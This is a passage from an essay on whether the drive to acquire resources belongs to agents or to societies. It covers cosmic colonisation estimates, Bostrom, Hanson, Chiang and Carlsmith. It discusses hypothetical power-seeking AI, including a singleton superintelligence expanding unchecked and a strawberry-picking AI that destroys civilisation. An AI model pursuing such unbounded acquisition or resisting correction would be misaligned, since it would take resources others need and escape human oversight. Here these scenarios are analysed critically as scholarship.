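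Launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, which would need engines only to slow down. In the fusion-powered version, two 15-tonne probes leave for each of 762 million galaxies. Together they need about $1.37\times10^{30}$ joules. The Sun gives out $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts, of which the collectors capture a third, and the launchers waste half of that. This leaves about $6.3\times10^{25}$ watts, so the launch takes

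$$\frac{1.37\times10^{30}}{6.3\times10^{25}}\approx 21{,}600\ \text{seconds},$$

or six hours.

| Engine for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

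Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about engines and intergalactic dust as the weakest. By their rocket equation, a fission probe needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes to stop. If the engine were half as efficient, the probe would need about 9,600 tonnes. Launching the whole fleet would then take nearly six days, which is still negligible on a cosmic scale, but fuelling it would take about two thirds of the uranium they expect Mercury to contain.

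The dust is a more serious hazard. A speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe moving at 99% of the speed of light, so they allow for 40 probes per galaxy to make sure that one arrives. The number required grows exponentially with the density of the dust. Ten times as much dangerous dust would raise the number to hundreds of trillions for the farthest galaxies. They concede that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

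*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) builds on this work but warns that new discoveries in cosmology could change the scenario dramatically. For now, the estimates make it plausible that the first probe would take only a small share of the resources of a civilisation that already controlled a star, but they can't show that any civilisation will reach that stage.

### The cost of waiting

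Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what humanity loses by leaving the stars alone for the time being. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to have about $10^{13}$ stars. If machines around each star could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second and simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$, the supercluster could support

$$\frac{10^{13}\times10^{42}}{10^{17}}=10^{38}$$

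minds at once. Counting a life as roughly a century, he put the loss at about $10^{29}$ potential lives for every second of delay. A more cautious estimate allows ten billion biological humans for each star and no simulated ones, and still comes to more than ten trillion lives a second.

He recommends safety over speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause would probably last years or decades. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of never colonising space would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

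Bostrom's argument is about what people ought to do, not what agents will do, but it quantifies Yudkowsky's point that someone who wants happy beings also needs matter. Bostrom writes of suns heating "empty rooms" and energy "being flushed down black holes". The dam builders who thought a river running to the sea was going to waste had a similar complaint, but they flooded valleys where people lived, whereas Bostrom wants to make room for more people.

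His figures count people who never come to exist as a loss. He also considers the view that only people who exist now or will exist later matter morally. On that view, an empty galaxy is no loss in itself, and delay is bad mainly if it keeps living people from benefiting. The calculation also requires future lives to be good, which he calls a weak assumption. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, treats whether the future has positive expected value as a separate question.

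### Expansion that most people do not want

Competition might also spread a civilisation across space without any singleton deciding that it should. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described how this could happen.

If stars are ten light years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, each trip takes 20 years. Colonists who stay at each star for 100 years before sending ships onward advance ten light years every 120 years, while those who stay for 1,000 years need 1,020. After a million years, the faster group has travelled about 83,000 light years and the slower group fewer than 10,000. Everyone at the frontier belongs to the faster group, even if it began as a tiny minority.

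In Hanson's model, this pressure continues until life at the frontier is barely sustainable. On average, only one of the ships a frontier colony sends out survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could give up part of that growth to travel faster, and they would become the new frontier. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, because colonists racing to expand have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit.

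He assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies can act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars. Armstrong and Sandberg dispute his further assumption that there will be many generations of colonies. If probes fly directly to their destinations, at most two steps separate any colony from its origin, and selection has little time to change values. This is a good reply to the wildfire argument, but it does not remove selection altogether, because the groups that launch probes may be very unlike those that stay at home.

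Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives for expanding into space. A religious movement might want to settle the stars, or a persecuted group might want to escape beyond pursuit. A government could try to stop them by sending "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the universe. Two civilisations that would both prefer an untouched cosmos might each seize it for fear of the other, so rivals can encourage expansion as well as prevent it.

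In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to the whole universe. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents others like us from arising there. Their argument hardly depends on individual motives, since even a few exceptions could have a vastly disproportionate effect. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

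They infer this partly from how early humanity seems to have appeared. If evolution has to pass several very improbable steps, most civilisations should arise much later than ours, unless expanding civilisations soon leave no room for latecomers. But as Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes, other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of such hard steps. His own model does without it. In a universe that was not itself expanding, the fraction of galaxies that probes had reached after time $T$ would be roughly

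$$f=1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi}{3}\,n\lambda u^3T^4\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of galaxies in a unit of volume, $\lambda$ the rate at which each of them launches probes and $u$ the probes' speed. Time appears to the fourth power because the probes spread in three dimensions while new launches keep occurring. If half the galaxies were full after some period, only about one in 65,000 would still be empty after twice as long.

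In an expanding universe like ours, Kipping finds that half of all galaxies would be full today if about one in a million had ever launched probes at a tenth of the speed of light. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. We see no sign of this, so such launches are probably extremely rare. This is compatible with Bostrom's view, because Kipping's launch rate combines the chance that a technological civilisation arises with the chance that it then expands. If nearly every capable agent expands, there must have been hardly any capable agents. We could also have missed such launches, since *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that machines might spread without visibly changing whole galaxies.

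Only some of these outcomes require competition.

| Outcome | What would be enough to produce it |
|---|---|
| Probes settle nearly every galaxy within range | One agent with cheap probes, something to gain and trust in its copies |
| Police probes guard galaxies that nobody uses | One agent that fears escapees or future rivals |
| A civilisation expands although most of its members object | A few dissenters whom nobody can stop |
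| Colonists rush onward and burn whatever they can use quickly | Many generations of competing colonies and no enforceable property rights |
| Expanding civilisations divide up the universe | Several of them, starting far apart |

### Taking matter that nobody owns

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a universe without other civilisations as "empty and value-less". Horkheimer would have seen this as reducing nature to mere stuff, but a lifeless galaxy, like the uninhabited asteroid, contains nobody to dominate. The difficulties come from how taking its resources affects everyone else.

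Nobody lives on Mercury, for example, but Armstrong and Sandberg would turn it into enough solar collectors to surround the Sun completely, inside the Earth's orbit. The Earth would go dark unless the collectors' operators left gaps. The operators would therefore decide how much sunlight everyone else received, which is the exclusion that Leiss described, on the scale of a solar system.

People could gain power over others in less spectacular ways. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post, considers whether one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world by seizing resources in space first. A reader replied that Earth has so much room for growth that the winner might not need to leave it. Herndon (2026), in *The new stakes of space exploration*, expects the victors of today's space race to have unprecedented power on Earth. Omohundro also predicts that goal-seeking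 systems will try to be first in every region they explore, partly to keep others from using what is there.

If the probes found microbes, using their planet would be domination by Arias-Maldonado's definition, but not by one that requires the victim to be an agent. If they found a civilisation, using its planet would be an ordinary case of taking what others need. A harder case is a galaxy that has no life yet but would have produced some later. Grabby civilisations prevent this by definition, so they decide who will ever exist there, and Lewis worried about a similar power over people not yet born.

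In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts humans who are never born as a loss. If he is right, the natives who would never evolve because we colonised their galaxy should count too. A defender could answer that colonising the galaxy is still better overall because it would hold far more happy lives than evolution would have produced. Farmers could use the same reasoning to justify taking land from hunter-gatherers, since farming feeds more people per acre. However, hunter-gatherers exist and can object, while the natives of a lifeless galaxy would never exist if we colonised it. Anyone who thinks that only actual people can have a complaint should conclude that settling the galaxy wrongs nobody, but should also accept that no one is deprived of a life if it stays empty.

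### Sharing space or leaving it alone

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies, but does not specify who owns material extracted there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international system to share the benefits, but none of the leading space powers has ratified it. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens to own and sell what they extract. Under the Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, extraction does not in itself count as national appropriation. In effect, the first to arrive may take resources from land that nobody may own.

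In 2019 the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that people use no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. They worried about exponential growth. If use grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years, so going from an eighth to everything takes three doublings, or about 60 years. A society that waited until shortages were obvious would have little time to change its economy.

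By Bostrom's argument, leaving the other seven eighths unused would be a waste, at least if using them posed no danger. The proposal would also restrain cosmic expansion less than it seems. Mercury contains less than 0.1% of the total mass of the planets, so by mass alone a civilisation could dismantle it, launch probes at every reachable galaxy and stay well within the limit. To restrain expansion, a rule would have to cover what leaves the solar system as well as how much people use inside it.

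Someone would also have to enforce it. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an online reply to Wei Dai, Hanson (1998) said that property rights would slow colonisation, but that catching colonists who had slipped ahead would take roughly exponentially more resources the further ahead they were. Police probes could reach the matter in space first and leave it unused, but their owner would then have power over everyone who might ever want to use it. An agreement made before anyone left would require much less force. A guest interviewed by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours observed that all humans still live on or just above one planet, and suggested settling some questions for all our descendants before they are too scattered to coordinate.

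## Whether the drive belongs to agents or to a society

An agreement to leave most of space alone could hold only if the parties were willing to take less than everything. Omohundro and Bostrom expect few capable agents to be willing to do so. Several critics reply that the two have mistaken the behavior of modern companies for the behavior of minds.

### A machine that behaves like a company

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses an example that Elon Musk gave in an interview. An AI given the job of picking strawberries redesigns itself to pick more, and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says most people find this absurd, and he argues that so many technologists take it seriously because they already work for organisations like this. Start-ups, he says, try to grow exponentially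 and destroy their competitors while ignoring the side effects. When Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, he writes, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

Chiang thinks the strawberry machine lacks insight, the psychologist's word for recognising one's own condition. Almost any adult can stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. People who run companies can presumably do so too, but the market does not reward them for it, and they learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". In 2021 Chiang made the point more generally, in a remark that *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) quotes: "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism."

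In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, 2025), James O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence from nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to a subculture of rationalists and futurists, and then to donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the systems, and that these warnings make them seem indispensable and draw attention away from present harms, such as the software that dictates the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers.

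Philip Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, uses Horkheimer and Adorno against Bostrom, though his target is Bostrom's writing on existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom wants people to prioritize reducing such risks because so many future lives are at stake. Højme objects that this turns arithmetic into a new myth, an authority that nobody may question, and that "humanity" in the abstract hides the people alive now. He imagines an asteroid six months away and a few spaceships that could carry colonists elsewhere. The rich, powerful and well connected would probably get most of the seats, and their survival would count as the survival of humanity.

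The spaceships are a good example of the exclusion that Leiss described, and anyone who writes about saving humanity should address it. But unfair boarding would not make it better for everyone to die. The example is also irrelevant to whether a machine would try to acquire the asteroid. Højme does not discuss the drive to acquire resources, and he gives late capitalism one sentence. His criticism applies much better to *Astronomical Waste*, which tells people what to value, than to Bostrom's predictions about what an agent would do.

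### Where the idea came from

The histories that Chiang and O'Sullivan tell do not fit together very well. RAND's strategists were planning for nuclear war rather than for a larger market share, and Minsky, who imagined the theorem-proving machine, was a professor. But even a correct history of the idea that the drive belongs to agents could not refute it. Marx remarked in 1862 that Darwin had found English society, with its competition and its new markets, among the plants and animals. He had a point, because Darwin had taken part of his theory from the economist Thomas Malthus. Natural selection occurs regardless of where the theory came from, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

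An idea's origin matters more when little else supports it. If technologists find endless expansion natural because of where they work, they may have assumed something they needed to argue for, which is a reason to check the premises, as Gallow and Tarsney did. O'Sullivan more or less accepts that the idea's origin shows no more than this. He credits superintelligence theorists with clarifying questions about control, and says his case for democratic decisions about AI does not depend on whether superintelligence ever arrives.

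Chiang's potentially stronger objection is that the notion of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends its time proving theorems too abstract for humans to follow. If so, Silicon Valley added the acquisitiveness itself. But the mathematician is a poor example, because a machine that valued only theorems could prove more of them with more computers, which is why Minsky's imagined machine consumed the Earth. To make the mathematician harmless, Chiang would have to add something, such as a limit on how many theorems it seeks or some concern for the people who own the computers.

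The serious objection to Bostrom's argument is that its premises hold only in a competitive market. Rivals in a market take customers from anyone who stops growing. A market also supplies a goal with no upper limit, since a sum of money can always be larger. Someone living outside a market might have neither such rivals nor such a goal.

### An agent with nobody to impress

Bostrom concedes much of this charge. He says people usually seek far more than they need, often for social reasons: they want status, mates, friends and influence. They probably less often want more for altruistic reasons, or for expensive projects unrelated to other people's opinion. Human greed is therefore poor evidence about how a machine would behave if it did not live in a society.

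He then considers whether such a machine would stop acquiring resources at some modest level, perhaps once it had enough computers to run its mind and a virtual world. He calls this supposition "entirely unwarranted". With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. The machine could use them to think faster, run longer, create new lives, back up its work or defend itself.

Defence is the weakest item on this list. A singleton has no serious rivals by definition, so its defences could protect it only from natural disasters, accidents, and enemies it had not yet met or had created itself. If it expands because it fears enemies, the argument depends on competition again. Backups, however, are useful even without competitors. The last librarian on Earth would still have a reason to keep a second copy of each book in a distant building if she wanted no book ever to be lost.

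So an agent with no rivals can still have a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom's reply does not address the idea that the limitless goal comes from markets, because he takes the agent's goal as given.

Bostrom is more careful about technology. He says the Luddites, who were handloom weavers, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanical looms, because the looms were going to make their skills obsolete. He concludes that better technology is a widely useful goal only if one specifies the social setting and whose values count. The same is true of resources. A coalfield is wealth to a mining company and a threat to the village on top of it. Bostrom's singleton never faces this difficulty, because it sets policy for everyone and only its own values count. A critical theorist could say that he has imagined a society in which one party has already won, rather than an agent without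 a society.

### A goal that nobody questions

The best answer available to critical theorists concerns how Bostrom defines the agent. He gives it skill at finding means and a final goal that it has reason to protect, and concludes that it will treat everything else as a means and want more of it. Horkheimer could reply that this is unsurprising, because Bostrom has given the agent only instrumental reason. It does not follow that every thinking being must have one fixed goal and maximise it.

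Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since he claims only that a capable machine could be single-minded. He also thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. That was more convincing in 2012 than it is now that language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing. But if single-minded agents are easy to build, the possibility of other kinds is not very reassuring.

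Insight also does not solve the problem in the way Chiang hopes. He says a superintelligent machine ought to realise that covering the planet with strawberries is not in its own interests, but this assumes it has some interest besides strawberries. If it has none, even long reflection might give it no reason to stop planting them.

Bostrom lists some reasons for an agent to change its goals. It might come to value keeping promises as an end in itself, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. If other people care what its goals are, it might change them to please or frustrate those people. It might have the goal of becoming compassionate. It might delete a part of its goals that it hardly ever uses, to save memory. His human example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

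Several of these reasons depend on other people, so a singleton would lose them. Isolation therefore removes both the wish for status and many of the occasions on which an agent might come to want something different. This supports Horkheimer's refusal to start from an isolated individual, because isolating an agent does more than remove social distortions. It also makes a real singleton more worrying, since nobody would be in a position to change its mind.

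Critical theorists have a serious weakness of their own, since they say that reason should judge ends but do not say how. *Book Review*, a discussion of Martin Jay's history of the Frankfurt School on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes the School for being more comfortable attacking others for lacking a unified morality than developing one itself. The School relied on the hope that history could reach a state free of contradictions, and the reviewer sees no reason to share that hope. Adorno refused on principle to describe the good society, much as Jewish tradition forbids images of God. This is little help to an engineer who has to give a machine a goal. Still, critical theorists can point out that a fixed goal is an assumption without having a theory of the good.

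### The wish for control on both sides

Joe Carlsmith, a writer who takes AI risk seriously, has raised some of the same doubts. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays from 2024, he asks whether the people who fear power-hungry machines want too much control themselves. According to Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, he used to advise a large philanthropic funder on the dangers of advanced AI, and he now works at Anthropic on Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave.

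In a lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith (2024) reconstructed a line of thought that he associates mainly with Yudkowsky and calls "deep atheism":

1. Nothing underlying the universe makes things turn out well.
2. Intelligence does not make agents good either, as in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. An agent that cared only about paperclips would use its powers of reflection to decide which bent pieces of metal counted.
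3. Most ways of arranging the matter in a room would be worthless, neither good nor bad. If nobody steers events, they will probably lead to something worthless.
4. Competition will not help, because it rewards anyone who gives up goodness for power.
5. To get a good future, agents with the right values must therefore be in control, and the only agent who certainly has your values is you.

Carlsmith notes that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Taken to its limit, it gives you a reason to distrust your best friend or your mother, if either became powerful enough. He also finds that some people who fear this ambition in machines share it. Yudkowsky wants to "eat the galaxies" in order to fill them with beings capable of wonder. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to install "a Gardener over the entire universe" who would optimise it for human values. Carlsmith writes that their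 only objection to a machine taking the universe is that "the wrong voraciousness won".

Carlsmith's reconstruction comes close to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, in which fear of whatever lies outside our control leads to mastery over nature and then over people. But his reconstruction does not depend on markets. He names capitalism, alongside evolution, only as an example of the competition that deep atheists distrust, and a socialist could accept all five steps. It therefore supports the capitalism objection less than one might expect. It also gives little support to the structural claim, because the argument starts from beliefs about the universe, and people can have goals without holding those beliefs.

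Carlsmith still considers the risk from power-seeking AI "disturbingly substantial". But he thinks the claim that agents will converge on the bad kinds of power-seeking is one of the weaker parts of the case, and he sees this as a source of hope. Besides goals that are quickly satisfied, he mentions goals that end on a certain date, after which an agent has no use for power. He adds that being willing to accept free and legitimate power is very different from trying to become a dictator.

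Carlsmith suspects that his own side overlooks what he calls "green", after a colour in the card game Magic: The Gathering. He means, roughly, respect for the world as one finds it. His model is Ogion, a wizard in a novel by Ursula Le Guin, who could use magic to keep off the rain but lets it fall. Carlsmith thinks this attitude often makes people too modest in their hopes for the future. But he observes that safety researchers have been trying to build something like it into machines, by designing systems that optimise less hard, have little impact on their surroundings or accept correction. Yudkowsky has largely given up on this work because he thinks such restraint goes against the nature of a mind that gets things done. Carlsmith wonders whether the fault lies instead with a philosophy that has no room for restraint. This is close to the critical theorists' objection, but engineers can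 investigate it by trying to build a capable system that leaves things alone.

### Foragers

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *The Original Affluent Society* that hunter-gatherers, who live without markets, did not keep wanting more. If he was right, wanting more does not come simply from having goals. He wrote that a people can be affluent by producing a lot or by wanting little. In 1948 researchers watched two groups of Aboriginal Australians in Arnhem Land, who spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. Both groups could have gathered more on any day. One of the researchers suggested that they judged how much was enough, and "when that is collected they stop". Foragers also have to carry whatever they own, so even a present can be a burden. Sahlins wrote that "Economic Man is a bourgeois construction", and he denied that foragers were holding back a natural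 greed, because in his view they had never developed any.

David Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, gives reasons to doubt Sahlins's account. One of the Arnhem Land groups consisted of nine adults and no children. The researchers had picked them up at a mission station and persuaded them to live on wild food, and by the fifth day several of the men were threatening to leave and buy flour and rice. A study of the !Kung in the Kalahari, who spent about 20 hours a week getting food, lasted four weeks and ended just before the lean season. Another Australian group needed two to five times as long. Kaplan also asks whether Sahlins had any direct evidence of what these people wanted.

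Most of these criticisms concern how hard foragers worked and how well they ate, and do less to weaken the claim that foragers stopped when they had enough. Two Australian scholars whom Kaplan quotes describe a "clearly defined ceiling" on how much food the clans sought, but they connect it with food rotting or being impossible to move. In that case the foragers stopped because more food would have been useless to them, as Bostrom would predict for agents who cannot store or convert what they collect.

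To tell whether people own little because they want little or because having more takes too much effort, one would have to see what they do when it takes less. The men who wanted flour may only have wanted the same dinner for less work. An ethnographer whom Sahlins quotes expected the !Kung to want more things as they met more Europeans, and reported that they felt inferior without clothes among clothed strangers. Wanting things for that reason would be the social motive that Bostrom concedes.

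The foragers left food uncollected, which refutes the claim that having any goal at all leads people to take whatever they can. This does not weaken the claim that agents keep acquiring when acquisition is easy and useful. It also gives less support than Sahlins thought to the claim that the drive comes from the form of a society, because the foragers had to carry everything they owned, so their behavior does not show what they would do if they could store goods.

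### Soviet planners

The Soviet Union abolished private capital but kept trying to master nature. In 1948 Stalin's government adopted a plan for the "transformation of nature", which included planting belts of forest across the southern steppe to keep out drying winds. From the 1960s, planners diverted so much water from the Aral Sea's two feeder rivers, mainly to grow cotton, that most of the lake eventually dried up.

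This damages any theory that blames private ownership. Some Marxists avoided the problem by calling the Soviet system "state capitalism", but *Book Review* notes that the term also covered New Deal America and Fascist Italy. The label is so broad that almost every industrial country confirms the theory. A better defence is that the Soviet Union had rivals abroad. In 1931 Stalin told industrial managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced nations and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Bookchin's explanation also fits the Soviet case, because the state, which used prisoners to build its dams, was certainly a hierarchy.

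Whaling is harder to explain by rivalry. Soviet fleets secretly killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported, and much of the catch went to waste. The plan measured success by the size of the catch, and crews earned bonuses for beating their targets. Planners then raised the targets, with no upper limit, so captains kept killing whales that the country hardly needed. This partly supports the structural claim, because an open-ended target led to endless taking without a market, but officials chose that target and could have chosen a different one.

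### A firm that must grow or fail

Imagine two bakeries in a town, each selling loaves for 100 cents that cost 90 cents to make. A bigger oven would bring the cost down to 70 cents, but it pays for itself only if the bakery doubles its sales. One baker buys the oven and lowers her price to 80 cents. The other baker, who may have wanted only a modest living, now loses 10 cents on every loaf if he matches her price. He needs a bigger oven too, and because the townspeople will not eat twice as much bread, he also needs customers in the next town.

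The baker's goal was bounded, so his expansion is explained by competition from his rival and not by the goal itself. The example weakens any attempt to treat the growth of companies as evidence of what goals do by themselves. Yet he would have needed the oven whether he was saving for early retirement, a hospital wing or a chain of bakeries, so this is a clear case of instrumental convergence produced by the market. The structural and social accounts describe the same behaviour here and differ only on whether it would continue without the market.

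The example also counts against Chiang's remedy. He wants companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour and practise capitalism differently, without abandoning it. But if the second baker decides the town has enough bread, he closes and his rival gets his customers. A rule binding both bakers would do more than one baker's insight. Many businesses are not in this position, however. A village barber can keep one chair for forty years because a bigger shop would not make haircuts much cheaper.

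### A singleton

A lone superintelligence is the hardest case for the social-form claim. Suppose its probes took few resources to build and it had a goal it could always advance further with more matter. It would then keep expanding even without a market, rivals or a class structure, so changing the relations among people would not stop it.

A critical theorist can answer that somebody must have built the machine, and that its goal would reflect the priorities of a particular company or army. That may explain where the goal came from, but the machine could keep pursuing it after those priorities had changed. The case would be stronger evidence against the social-form claim if anyone had built such a machine. For now, it shows only what would follow from a certain kind of goal under certain conditions, and a different society might never create those conditions.

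Some people would like to build a singleton to end competition. Alexander wants his Gardener because he expects rivals to sacrifice every other value to stay ahead, much as Hanson's colonists do at the frontier. Carlsmith reports that Alexander admits central control risks another Stalin. People who blame rivalry for domination have reason to be wary of this remedy, because it would make the future depend entirely on one agent's goal.

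### Who is acquiring resources now

Companies are already acquiring enormous amounts of land, equipment and energy for AI. O'Sullivan observes that people now treat computing power like oil or grain, as a resource to stockpile and control. He writes that Microsoft alone has invested 13 billion dollars in OpenAI. Private firms and their investors will keep the gains if the promised breakthroughs come, but he expects the public to bear the sunk costs of energy-hungry data centres if they do not.

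Omohundro's list of space, matter and free energy summarizes fairly well what the companies are buying. But humans direct these companies, so the spending is not evidence that the machines have a drive to acquire resources. The experiments on AI agents are a better guide to whether they do.

Companies might seek computing power because it is useful for almost any product they could sell, even if they do not yet know which. Omohundro and Bostrom describe this kind of reason. Companies might also be driven by rivalry. O'Sullivan says each company justifies its speed by pointing to competitors who might be less careful, and that the contest between the United States and China makes restraint look unpatriotic. He also thinks that talk of superintelligence helps sustain the companies' valuations, since investors may not apply the usual tests to a firm that is building humanity's last invention.

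Heavy spending is compatible with all of these reasons, so its size cannot show which matters most. An enforceable limit on how much any of the companies could build would help to show this. If they are building mainly because computing power is useful, they would build up to the limit and lobby to raise it, but if they are building mainly out of fear of one another, some might welcome it. Whatever the reason, a long lease on a site with a good power supply keeps others from using it, which is enough for Leiss's argument about exclusion.

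*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* treats the fair division of AI's energy costs as a problem of capitalist incentives, and contrasts it with faults in the models, such as answering confidently without evidence. The drive to acquire resources involves both kinds of problem. Engineers may be able to build a system that stops acquiring resources when it has enough, but its owners will decide whether to sell that system or one that continues.

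O'Sullivan suggests that the public or cooperatives could own key computing resources, which would change who makes the decisions and who benefits. The Soviet case gives little reason to expect that this would reduce construction, because a government that feared a foreign rival might build just as many data centres. O'Sullivan also proposes international limits on the most dangerous research, which would address the rivalry itself.
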